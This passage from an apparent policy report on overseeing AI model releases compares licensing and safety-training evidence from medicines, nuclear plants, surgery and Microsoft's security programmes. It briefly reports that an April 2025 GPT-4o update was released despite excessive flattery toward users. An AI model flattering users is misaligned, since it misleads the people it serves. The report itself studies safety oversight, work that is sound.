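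A Qualified Person may refuse to certify a batch, and the company then can't lawfully put it on the market. The directive doesn't forbid the company to dismiss the person, so protection against dismissal depends on national employment law. But a manufacturer that replaces its Qualified Person unexpectedly must inform the regulator immediately, so an official will know to ask why. Qualified Persons are also under pressure from national authorities, which can suspend them if they face proceedings for neglecting the job.

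American reactor operators are a looser comparison because they run a plant rather than approve a product, so they resemble an AI developer's on-call responders as much as its release approvers. But they each hold a personal licence to make safety decisions, and the history of that licence shows what an examination can miss.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The four operators on duty, all of whom held federal licences, saw a high water level in one part of the system, concluded that there was too much water, and cut back the emergency pumps that were supplying more. Part of the reactor core then melted.

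A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found the training of Three Mile Island's operators greatly deficient. The commission thought it might have been adequate for normal running but paid too little attention to serious accidents. The training simulator could not reproduce the combination of rising water level and falling pressure that the operators faced. Candidates could fail the emergency procedure sections of the licensing exam and still pass on their average score. The commission also found that a valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, as a similar one later did at Three Mile Island. After the Ohio incident, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged his company to give operators clearer instructions, but the advice never reached Three Mile Island.

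The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by raising the overall pass mark for its operator examination from 70% to 80%, with at least 70% in every section. It added questions on heat transfer and fluid flow, which the operators had needed in order to understand their instruments, and made simulator tests part of the examination. It also required plants to put an adviser with engineering training on each shift. Today a licence lasts six years. Operators requalify in cycles of no more than two years, with a written examination and an annual operating test, and they must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep the licence active.

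Nuclear plant operators may shut down a reactor they judge unsafe, and industry standards require plants to write this authority into their procedures. Federal law forbids employers to punish nuclear workers for raising safety concerns or for refusing to break nuclear safety law. Workers can complain to the Department of Labor, and the NRC can penalise the plant.

### Whether AI release approvers should need a licence

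The main objection to licensing the people who approve AI releases is that there is no agreed body of knowledge to test them on. The developers' own documents support this. Google DeepMind's framework says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its danger levels was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, so a detailed syllabus might be out of date before the first exam.

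Three Mile Island strengthens the objection. The operators there had passed a poor licensing examination and were unprepared for the accident, but their licences gave others reason to assume they were prepared. An AI licence could mislead a board or a regulator in the same way, particularly if the largest developers wrote the exam questions.

Supporters of licensing can reply that some of what an approver needs to know is already settled. An approver should know which results the company's framework requires before release, when a changed model needs new tests, and how quickly the law requires a report of a serious incident. Approvers also need basic statistics. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be close to 1%, which would mean a great many failures in a product with 500 million users. An approver should also ask how hard the testers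 tried to get the model to perform well. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best, though it judged the resulting risk to be low.

Examiners could test the duty to stop with a simulation, as the NRC does. They would give the candidate the file for an imaginary release, with strong user figures, a launch date and a fault that appears only in the testers' notes, and see whether the candidate refuses to approve it. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives its earlier safety drills, a broadly similar kind of rehearsal, lower priority than continuous attempts to break the safeguards.

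This reply seems right, but it supports only a modest licence. A Qualified Person compares each batch with a specification that a regulator has already approved. AI approvers have nothing comparable for most of what a model might do, and in April 2025 OpenAI's approvers had no measure of flattery. An examination in procedure alone would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because neither account suggests that anyone skipped a required check. The statistics paper and the simulated release would have been more relevant to the mistake. We can't know whether they would have changed the decision, since the approvers may have understood the data and still wanted to launch.

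Passing an examination also doesn't prevent a developer from overruling an approver who refuses a release. Boeing employees who approved parts of its aircraft on the regulator's behalf had technical expertise, but Boeing still paid their salaries. A law modelled on the medicines directive could require a developer to tell the regulator whenever it overrules a release approver who has refused consent, or replaces one unexpectedly. The approval procedures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish contain no such step.

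## Does safety training reduce accidents?

Safety training reliably increases what people know and usually changes how they work, but the evidence that it prevents accidents is much weaker. The most encouraging results come from programmes that changed how whole teams work, such as one that had American surgical staff hold a briefing before each operation. All of this evidence is from outside AI, mainly from hospitals, offices, farms and factories. The studies closest to AI work are those of phishing and secure-coding courses.

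### From the classroom to the accident record

A safety course first changes what workers know, believe and intend to do. If those changes last, they affect behaviour and hazards on the job, and in the longer run they may reduce injuries. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) uses this sequence to organise the results of 22 randomised trials.

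Safety training can lose some of its benefit at each step between learning a procedure and preventing an accident. Workers may forget the procedure, or remember it but skip it because the right tool is in another building. Others may follow it and be hurt by a hazard the course didn't cover. In a hypothetical case, 80 of 100 workers learn a procedure, 60% of those use it when they should, and the procedure could prevent a quarter of the accidents at their site. The course would then produce high test scores but prevent only about 12% of accidents (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.25).

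Effects of that size are hard to detect because accidents are rare. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, cite a survey in which 2.9% of EU workers had an accident in a year. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 12,000 workers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a course that cut this rate by a fifth. The median trial in Robson's review had 209 participants, of whom about six would have an accident in a year at the EU rate.

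Researchers therefore tend to measure things that are easier to track than injuries, such as scores on a quiz at the end of a course or how often observers see nurses follow infection precautions. But Li, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Concrete Outcomes*, warn that these measures don't necessarily reflect injury rates.

### What the reviews found

Michael Burke of Tulane University and his colleagues published the best-known review in 2006. They pooled 95 studies published between 1971 and 2003 and sorted the courses by how much the learner had to do. Lectures, videos and pamphlets counted as least engaging, and hands-on practice as most engaging. According to *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)*, more engaging courses taught people more and did more to reduce accidents and illness, though the results for behaviour were mixed.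 Overall, the most engaging methods were about three times as effective as the least engaging.

That figure is less reliable than it sounds. Burke's team compared the average results for each type of course, so the difference could partly reflect the kinds of workplace that pay for hands-on practice. Robson and colleagues also note that when Burke's team used only studies with a comparison group, the effect on health was small and appeared only for highly engaging courses.

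Robson's review looked for trials that directly compared a more engaging course with a less engaging one. Only three good enough trials measured behaviour, and they found almost no difference. But each course lasted a single session, which was under an hour in two of the trials, so it remains plausible that practice works better than lectures. The benefit may also depend on how severe the hazard is. Burke (2011) reports a later analysis of 113 studies, with 24,694 workers in 16 countries, in which more engaging methods worked considerably better than less engaging ones when the hazard was severe. For milder hazards, the methods worked about equally well.

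Robson and colleagues found strong evidence that training changes behaviour, but insufficient evidence that it improves health, which covers injuries, illnesses and symptoms. *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* (Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) found the same decline from behaviour to health using far more data, from 157 studies. The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

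| Outcome | Robson and colleagues: median effect in randomised trials | Bisbey and colleagues: average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 2.52 (two trials, too few to judge) | 1.18 |
| Behaviour at work | 1.09 (strong evidence) | 0.61 |
| Health | −0.04 (insufficient evidence) | 0.15 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.18 means the average trained worker does better than about 88% of untrained workers, while an effect of 0.15 reduces that figure to about 56%. With no effect, it would be 50%.

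Robson's result for health does not show that training is useless. The negative numbers came from two trials of office computer users, who reported their own aches and pains. Three trials of training for other hazards found tiny benefits. In one, Danish farmers had a half-day safety check of their farms and then a one-day course that included a meeting with injured farmers. They reported safer behaviour six months later, but the effect on injuries was 0.06, well below the 0.15 that the reviewers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth counting.

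Bisbey and colleagues also found that training generally had weaker effects when it aimed to protect people outside the organisation than when it aimed to protect employees. This matters for AI because the worst harm from a badly tested model would fall mostly on people outside the organisation.

Li and colleagues considered only studies that counted actual injuries. Of the 35 they found, 17 reported a significant reduction. Both randomised trials in manufacturing found fewer injuries, while only one construction study did. The construction courses were mostly lectures, and the successful factory programmes usually involved more active teaching or combined teaching with other measures. Fourteen of the 35 studies had no control group, so any reductions they reported might have happened without the training, for example if an employer introduced it after an unusually bad year.

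Dyreborg and colleagues used 100 studies to compare training with the alternatives. Engineering changes reduced injuries most, especially when they worked without anyone having to decide to use them. Changes aimed at a whole group or organisation also did better than attempts to change individuals. They describe training as "not effective in the absence of other efforts", though they accept that it has an essential role. For an AI developer, the equivalent of an engineering change might be a system that won't export a model's weights until two people approve. That would probably protect the weights better than training staff not to copy them.

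*The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes* (Hutchinson, Luria and colleagues, 2022) found that training improved safe working less in high-risk industries than in low-risk ones, but improved safety climate more. A company in a high-risk industry that evaluated its training with a staff survey of safety climate could therefore conclude that the training had worked well when behaviour had changed only a little.

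### Compulsory courses

A law requiring training might achieve less than the courses in these studies, because employers who volunteer for a study probably care more about the result. Researchers have rarely tested this. *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment*, a survey of the evidence on government safety measures, found 21 studies of inspections and two of training initiatives.

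The limited evidence does not look impressive. *Virtual learning environment and its relationship with worker characteristics* describes a study of compulsory training for construction workers, in which attitudes to safety improved by 3.78%. Norway's requirement that every business leader take health and safety training is a closer parallel to a training rule for AI release approvers. *The Impact of Business Leaders’ Formal Health and Safety Training* (Dahl, Rundmo and Olsen, 2022) used data from inspections of 29,224 companies and found a positive link between this training and sound safety management systems. But a sound system is only indirect evidence of fewer accidents, and the link may exist because leaders who obey the law on training also tend to obey other laws.

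*Impact of personal protective equipment in preventing occupational injuries* pooled six studies and found that the odds of injury were 81% higher among workers without formal safety training. These studies recorded training and injuries at a single point in time, so they can't show that the lack of training caused the injuries. Employers who train their staff may also buy better equipment, which could account for much of the difference.

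### Crew resource management

Airlines developed the best-known form of team training after several accidents in which crews failed to share what they knew. In December 1978 a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear fault. His colleagues mentioned the falling fuel level but did not press the point. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

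Airlines came to call this training crew resource management. It teaches junior crew to state a concern plainly and captains to ask for concerns. It also teaches crews to divide up the work in an emergency, so that one person keeps flying the aircraft while another looks for the fault. Crews typically practise together in a simulator and then discuss how they did. Everyone in the Portland cockpit was a qualified pilot or engineer, so another technical course would not have addressed the problem.

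Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 28 evaluations of this training in 2006. They found that trainees liked it but that the results for learning and behaviour were mixed, and they could not tell whether it had made anyone safer. In 2008 Paul O'Connor and colleagues, including Salas, pooled 16 studies and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge, but they did not establish an effect on accidents.

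Aviation may never provide evidence that safety training reduces accidents. Airline crashes are so rare that one company's record reveals almost nothing about whether a course works. Regulators also made the training standard across the industry, which left few untrained crews for comparison. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but engines, warning systems and air traffic control also improved, so the effect of training is hard to isolate.

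### Deaths in trained and untrained hospitals

Surgery offers a better test because deaths are common enough to count. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, adapted crew resource management for its operating theatres. After two months of preparation, each hospital closed its theatres for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could attend lectures, watch videos and do group work together. Afterwards the teams had to follow a checklist to hold a briefing before operations and a debriefing after them. For a year, coaches telephoned every few months to ask how it was going.

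*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had received the training with 34 that had not yet received it. It counted deaths within 30 days in a sample of 182,409 operations, adjusting for how ill the patients were.

| | Trained hospitals | Hospitals not yet trained |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 operations, before | 17 | 15 |
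| Deaths per 1,000 operations, after | 14 | 14 |
| Absolute change | −3 | −1 |
| Relative change | −18% | −7% |

The 18% relative fall took a patient's risk of dying from 1.7% to 1.4%, which is 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. Some of that fall would probably have happened without the training, since deaths also fell by 1 per 1,000 elsewhere. Subtracting this leaves 2 fewer deaths per 1,000, or one life saved for every 500 operations. That would be an excellent result for a programme that took a day of teaching and a few telephone calls.

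But the hospitals were not randomly assigned. The trained group's death rate started 2 per 1,000 higher than the other group's, which equals the apparent benefit, and both groups finished at 14 per 1,000. Hospitals that have an unusually bad year tend to improve the next year whatever they change, which could explain some of the pattern.

Neily and colleagues tried to correct for this. They calculated how likely each hospital was to have received the training, given its size, location, complexity and earlier results, and then compared hospitals with similar chances. After this matching, the trained hospitals' improvement was about one and a half times that of the others, down from about two and a half times. If deaths would have fallen by 7% anyway, a fall one and a half times as large is about 10%. From a starting point of 17 deaths per 1,000 operations, the difference is roughly 0.6 deaths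 per 1,000, or one life for every 1,700 operations.

Matching can't correct for differences between hospitals that nobody measured. Regional directors chose their preferred training dates partly by how ready their hospitals were. The readier hospitals may have had better managers or more cooperative chief surgeons, and might have improved even without the training.

The study's stronger evidence is that deaths fell by a further 0.5 per 1,000 for every additional quarter a hospital spent in the programme, and fell more where staff reported holding more briefings. Teams could also explain how a briefing had helped. In some cases they had discovered just before surgery that the patient was taking a blood thinner, or needed an implant that nobody had brought. However, only 14 hospitals had completed four quarters by the end of the study, and they were not randomly selected. The training probably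 saved lives, but it could be well below one for every 500 operations.

Later studies of surgical teams have not settled the matter. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* describes a trial by Duclos and colleagues that did assign hospitals at random. Deaths fell significantly in both the trained and untrained hospitals, with no significant difference between the two groups. Looking only at the trained hospitals would have made the training appear responsible for the fall. However, the trial's margin of error was too wide to rule out either a large benefit or serious harm.

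The Veterans Health Administration could have avoided much of this doubt with little extra effort. It couldn't train every hospital at once, so when more than one was ready, it could have chosen their order at random.

### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist prompts a team to confirm, for example, that it has the right patient and is about to operate on the right part of the body. Researchers tested it in eight hospitals in eight cities, some rich and some poor, and published the results in 2009. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11% to 7%. *Surgical checklists* gives these as relative reductions of 47% and 36%. Hospitals around the world adopted the list.

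Ontario's government then required hospitals to report publicly whether they were using a checklist, which in practice made checklists compulsory. A 2014 evaluation by David Urbach and colleagues compared 109,341 patients before the change with 106,360 after it, making it by far the largest of the 13 studies in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but chance could explain both decreases.

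One explanation is that the 2009 study overstated the checklist's effect. It compared the same hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist and, as Neily and colleagues point out, had no control group. The hospitals knew that researchers were watching them, and they may have improved in other ways during the same months. If this explanation is right, the Ontario result is roughly the checklist's true effect.

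Defenders of checklists reply that Ontario's hospitals did not really use them. Hospitals reported almost complete compliance, but a nurse can tick all 19 boxes without discussing them with the surgeon. If checklists work by making people talk to one another, a form that nobody discusses should have no effect. *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* describes an attempt to apply this idea in South Carolina, where hospitals could join a twelve-part programme to change how surgical teams behave. Deaths later fell in the hospitals that completed the programme but not in the others. However, the hospitals had volunteered, and those that completed the programme are unlikely to be typical.

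A more mundane explanation is that Ontario's patients were less than half as likely to die as those in the 2009 study even before the checklist, so there was less room for improvement. Another is that Urbach's team compared three months before with three months after, which may be too short for habits to change. The result is also compatible with a modest benefit. The fall from 0.71% to 0.65% is a relative reduction of about 8%, which, if real, would mean about 60 fewer deaths per 100,000 operations.

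These explanations can all be partly true, and the low starting risk must account for some of the difference. The argument about superficial use is probably right too, but its supporters need a way to check it. If they look at whether a hospital's death rate fell before judging whether it used the checklist properly, no result could count against them. Instead, an observer in the operating theatre could record whether the team stopped and talked, before anyone knew the outcome.

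Studies elsewhere have also produced conflicting results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety*, which reviews 25 of them, includes an American study of the checklist combined with team training and coaching. The death rate did not improve. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, while infections after heart surgery rose from 7.4% to 13.9%, though this rise could be due to chance. A hospital that measures so many outcomes could easily find one that makes its programme look successful.

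### The conditions under which training has worked

The successful programmes tended to include practice at the task, though not always during the course. The veterans' hospitals taught mainly by lecture and discussion, and staff then practised at every briefing for a year. That practice may explain why a fairly ordinary training day did so well. An AI developer could similarly have testers look for a planted fault in a real evaluation within days of learning how such faults arise.

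Feedback also helps to change behaviour. In one randomised trial in Robson's review, office workers or their supervisors received feedback on the hazards in their own workgroup, in sessions of about an hour. Behaviour improved greatly with all three versions of the feedback, but symptoms did not improve with any of them. The evidence that feedback changes behaviour therefore seems stronger than the evidence that it prevents harm.

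Training a whole team together makes sense when safety depends on one person telling another something unwelcome. A surgeon is more likely to listen to a nurse's challenge if both were taught, in the same session, that nurses should speak up. No study here isolates the effect of training together, but the veterans' hospitals thought it important enough to stop surgery for a day. The equivalent at an AI company would be to train the people who test a model alongside those who approve its release.

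Staff also need authority to act on what they have learned, though the evidence for this is indirect. Dyreborg and colleagues found that changing the organisation works better than changing individuals, and the veterans' programme expected everyone in the operating theatre to speak up about safety risks. The invented engineer had the skill she needed, but she could not reopen her test result because she lacked the authority.

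Finally, the benefits of training can fade. The review that describes the Duclos trial also reports a study by Forse and colleagues, in which surgical deaths fell from 2.7% to 1% nine months after team training but had risen to 1.5% a year later. That study had no control group. Repeated training did well in a better study, a German trial of 521 nursing students that compared seven sessions on skin care over three years with an information leaflet. The effect on health was 0.60, much larger than in most of the trials reviewed by Robson and colleagues, who consider the result worth following up. The regular requalification of American reactor operators serves a similar purpose to these repeated sessions.

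None of these studies shows how often AI staff would need to repeat their training. A developer could find out by training its teams in random order and giving all of them the same simulated emergency every few months. It would have to measure how quickly people found the fault and whether they stopped the system, because it could not wait for enough real accidents to count.

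## What has security training achieved in software companies?

Microsoft had far fewer serious flaws to fix in its server software after it trained thousands of engineers in 2002. But it introduced compulsory tools, reviews and safer default settings at about the same time, and never measured how much the training contributed. A randomised experiment at an American hospital system tested phishing training on its own and found that it made very little difference. None of this evidence comes from frontier AI developers, but software companies are their closest precedent because they employ similar engineers, release products quickly, and outsiders suffer much of the harm when their products fail.

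### The Windows halt of 2002

In 2001 two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, hit Microsoft's customers. In January 2002 Bill Gates emailed all Microsoft staff, telling them to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. The Windows division then stopped writing new code (Directions on Microsoft, 2002).

In Stevenson's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, the company's director of security assurance describes the training. In the last week of January, about four trainers taught all 8,500 people who contributed to Windows, filling a large conference room ten times. Developers, testers and program managers each had their own course. From 1 February to the end of March, they all worked only on security. They began with threat modelling, working out what an attacker might want from each part of a product and how they could get it. They then reviewed the code and attacked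 their own software, and an individual developer had to sign off every file in Windows. Later that year, the teams behind Office, SQL Server and several other products paused their normal work for one to two months.

Staff therefore used what they had learned within days, on their own code, while nobody was asking them for new features. Microsoft had already tried training under ordinary conditions. From early 2000, a central security team taught product teams and helped them review their work, including throughout the development of Windows XP. By late 2001, Lipner's team had decided this was not enough. The comparison is rough because the two efforts differed in many ways, but the earlier one is the closest Microsoft came to trying training and advice without halting feature work.

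### The Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft then made the emergency effort routine. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe a process that became compulsory for any product that would handle personal data, connect to the internet or be used in an organisation:

- The central security team assigns an adviser when planning starts.
- The product team models threats while it designs the software.
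- Scanning tools search the code for known kinds of mistake, and "fuzzing" tools feed the program malformed data to see whether it breaks.
- Engineers also review code by hand, because the tools miss some errors.
- Two to six months before the software is finished, the central team carries out a Final Security Review and tells senior managers whether it looks ready for customers.

Engineers also had to take security training every year, typically for half a day. Lipner and Howard thought the training was essential because new graduates who had studied security tended to know about cryptography but not the common coding errors that let attackers in.

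The early results looked impressive. Microsoft issued 40 security bulletins rated critical or important for Windows 2000 Server in its first 320 days on the market, and nine for its successor, Windows Server 2003, a fall of 78%. eWeek later gave totals of 62 and 24, a fall of 61%.

Lipner and Howard rightly called it "premature" to make conclusive claims. The figures compare one product with its predecessor, and they count only flaws that somebody found and Microsoft announced. For two other products, Microsoft compared equal periods before and after a major update. Some decline was likely in those two cases anyway, because the company had already fixed the flaws that were easiest to find. But outsiders were probably searching Microsoft's products harder after the worms, which would have raised the later counts. The improvement was probably real, though its exact size is doubtful.

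It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from training, because some of the changes worked whether or not a developer remembered the course. Windows Server 2003 switched off features that most customers didn't need and gave others fewer privileges. Microsoft also built it with a compiler setting that often makes a program stop with an error when an attacker overruns its memory, instead of running the attacker's code. The web server in Windows Server 2003 needed only one security bulletin in two years, for a flaw in a component that Windows did not install by default.

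But people had to decide which features to switch off, and threat modelling helped them decide. The central security team considered it the most valuable part of the process, though this was an opinion, not a measurement. Threat modelling has to be taught, but the training probably mattered mainly because Microsoft also required the work that used it and had an independent team check the result.

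### The stolen key and the 2024 verdict

In May 2023, hackers whom the US government links to China began reading the email of senior American officials. They had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. They got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

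The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) traced the failure to ordinary decisions. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped that year after a large cloud outage and did not finish the automatic system meant to replace the manual process. It had no alarm for keys that were too old. A separate error let the key, which was meant for consumer accounts, open government mailboxes. The State Department discovered the intrusion with an alert it had built itself, using logs Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service.

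The board, a panel of officials and private-sector experts, judged Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and found that the company had moved away from the principles in Gates's email. It also compared Microsoft with its competitors and concluded that other large cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, had automated key replacement where it could after hackers attacked it in 2009. The comparison makes the board's verdict less dependent on hindsight, which can make almost any company look careless after a breach.

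A course in writing secure code would not have prevented this. The Security Development Lifecycle focused on finding flaws in a product before release, but the old key was a problem in running a service. Replacing keys by hand risked another outage that customers would notice immediately, while leaving an old key in place caused no visible trouble for two years.

### The Secure Future Initiative

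Microsoft had announced a new programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the board reported. By April 2025 the company had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to it for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) reports that the company had also made security part of every employee's performance review. Unlike in 2002, Microsoft did not stop product development, and Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* for that reason rejected the company's claim that this was the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history. The board had suggested that Microsoft consider giving security priority over new features until it had made substantial improvements.

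Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives the latest figures for both training and enforced controls. More than 99% of full-time employees had completed a compulsory course. Phishing-resistant sign-in methods covered 99.97% of user and device combinations at the company. Default settings prevented 83% of its software build pipelines from fetching components from unapproved sources.

The course figure shows only that people finished the course. The sign-in figure is better evidence about risk, because an employee who is fooled by a fake login page has no reusable password to give away. The 83% figure is also useful, since it means that roughly one pipeline in six still lacked the protection. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their targets, three as close to reaching them and twelve as having made significant progress. All of these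 numbers come from the company and describe work done, so they don't establish that intrusions have become rarer.

### The phishing experiment at UC San Diego Health

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send staff fake ones and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, using ten different emails over eight months in 2023.

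The hospital system randomly assigned staff to five groups of roughly 3,950. People in the control group who clicked on an email saw only an error page. People in the other groups who clicked saw one of four lessons. Each lesson was either a page to read or a set of questions, and was either general or about the email they had just clicked on. The table shows how often people clicked on five of the ten emails.

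| Subject of the fake email | Control group | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Across all ten emails, trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference was statistically significant, but the choice of email affected click rates far more than training did. A company that sent harder-to-spot emails in January and easier ones in June could easily believe its training had worked. Ho and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why earlier studies without a control group reported larger benefits.

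Such a small reduction does little against an attacker who needs only one victim. If he emails 100 people who each have an independent 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is above 99.9%, and remains so even if training cuts each person's chance to 8.3%.

One reason for the weak result is that only people who clicked got a lesson, about a tenth of recipients in a typical exercise. Yet 56% of staff clicked at least once during the eight months, so many who avoided one email clicked on another. People also mostly ignored the lessons, ending more than half of the sessions within ten seconds and completing only 24%. Staff who finished a question-and-answer lesson were 19% less likely to click later than those who left it unfinished, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

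Everyone also had to take an annual online course, much of it about this kind of deception. Staff who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as staff who were overdue, having last taken it more than a year earlier. Ho and colleagues could not compare them with people who had never taken the course, so it may have given everyone a small lasting benefit. They suspect that compulsory courses lead people to complete them without thinking about the material. Research on safety training in general has found smaller effects on behaviour than on knowledge.

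Ho and colleagues recommend that organisations with limited money consider technical protection first, such as hardware sign-in keys or password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. Their experiment covered one hospital system and measured clicks, not stolen passwords. They also did not test whether training makes staff report suspicious emails faster, which could help a security team even if some people still click.

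### Writing code with AI

Engineers who write code themselves can think about security as they go. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (*From Preventive to Reactive*, 2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about how AI coding assistants had changed this, and watched 14 of them complete a programming task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first instruction to the AI (one passage of the paper says 12), although they had just discussed it in the interview. Only two caught a security flaw that the task had not pointed out.

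One of those two asked the AI for a feature that let users update their profiles, and saw that the program took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit another person's profile by changing a number. The other asked the AI, after it had finished, whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a kind of attack he had not considered. Years of experience did not predict who would do well.

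Bappy and colleagues conclude that attention to security moves from writing code to reviewing it. Review comes later, when a deadline is nearer and the code already appears to work. Several developers said their employers' pressure to ship discouraged the extra effort, and one blamed executives who pushed AI tools without understanding the risks. Another admitted he had become lazy and no longer read code line by line. Some reviewed code for customers more carefully than code for internal use. That would be a poor habit at an AI company, where internal code may run the safety tests or protect the model weights.

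The study was small and had no group working without AI, so its evidence for a change over time is mostly what developers said about themselves. It did not vary the pressure to ship, and one participant said he would have been harder to satisfy in his real job. Newer models may add security checks without being prompted to.

Checking for security weaknesses later in development need not be worse than checking earlier, if the later checks are thorough and compulsory. Microsoft now uses a system of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its cloud services, and its engineers have confirmed more than 90% of those it reports. But that figure does not measure how many weaknesses the system misses, and some early design choices are hard to reverse.

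### What AI developers can copy

AI developers have email, passwords and signing keys like any other software company, so they can use the same controls against stolen credentials almost unchanged. They could also copy Microsoft's 2002 halt by stopping feature work for a few weeks before a major release, teaching their engineers and testers how dangerous behaviour escapes detection, and having them look for it in their own model straight away. That would probably cost an AI company more than it cost Microsoft if customers can switch to a rival's newer model within days.

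The Final Security Review is harder to copy, because it depends on the product barely changing for months before release. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was part of a much faster release cycle. A developer could keep the full review for new models and use a shorter one for updates, but it would need a rule for deciding when an update changes a model enough to count as a new one.

Software security tools look for known kinds of error, and an engineer can usually correct the faulty lines. A model's behaviour comes from its training, so there may be no line to correct, and testers may have no agreed definition of the fault, as happened with flattery in GPT-4o. AI developers also have no equivalent of security bulletins, which would let outsiders compare the number of serious faults from one model to the next. When Microsoft's checks missed something, it could send customers a patch. An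 AI company can similarly update a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one whose weights it has published.

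## How does compliance erode under cost and schedule pressure?

A shortcut saves time or money immediately, while the accident it makes more likely may never happen. People who take a shortcut and see no harm tend to repeat it, and their managers, who see only the saving, have little reason to object. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, explained why everyday work tends to move towards danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how experts come to accept warning signs, and Scott Snook, a US Army officer, described how daily practice drifts away from written rules. Their research covered older industries, spaceflight and the military, not AI developers.

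### Cost, effort and the edge of safe work

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes people at work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first, staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and the work is unsafe beyond the third. People have much freedom within this space because no instruction can fix every detail of a job. They try small variations from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas.

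But two steady pressures act on these variations. Managers ask for more output at lower cost, which moves the work away from bankruptcy. Staff look for easier ways to do things, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures tend to push the work towards the limit of safety. A company can see its losses in the accounts and staff know when they are exhausted, but people may not know they have reached the limit of safety until they have crossed it.

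Backup protections can hide the erosion of compliance. Because hazardous plants have several layers of defence, someone who skips one usually sees nothing go wrong. In an invented example, two teams at an AI developer check every model for the same dangerous fault, and each team misses it 1 time in 20. If their mistakes are independent, the fault gets past both teams 1 time in 400. Both teams are busy and each knows the other is also checking, so each trims its checks until it misses the fault 1 time in 5. The fault now gets past both teams 1 time in 25, 16 times as often as before, though neither has done anything that looks reckless.

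Rasmussen found a similar pattern in the 1987 Zeebrugge disaster, in which a car ferry sailed with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Truck companies had routinely overloaded their vehicles, passenger managers had let too many people aboard, and operations managers had pressed the crew to work faster. Each was trying to save money or time in one part of the business, and none could see how their decisions combined.

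Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could counter the pressure to reduce cost and effort, but only while they continued, because that pressure never stops. Wider safety margins may not help much either, since people tend to use up the extra room. He preferred to make the edge of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it.

The model describes the direction in which a company moves, but nobody can use it to calculate how close a particular company is to an accident or how fast it is approaching one. Nor does a company that goes fifty years without an accident refute it. The model is useful in practice as a reason to expect safety measures to weaken unless someone keeps working on them.

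### How experts come to accept a warning sign

Rasmussen's model doesn't explain why engineers who examine a danger closely might still accept it. Vaughan studied this at NASA after the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the official report had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers" who broke the rules, but she found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision procedure.

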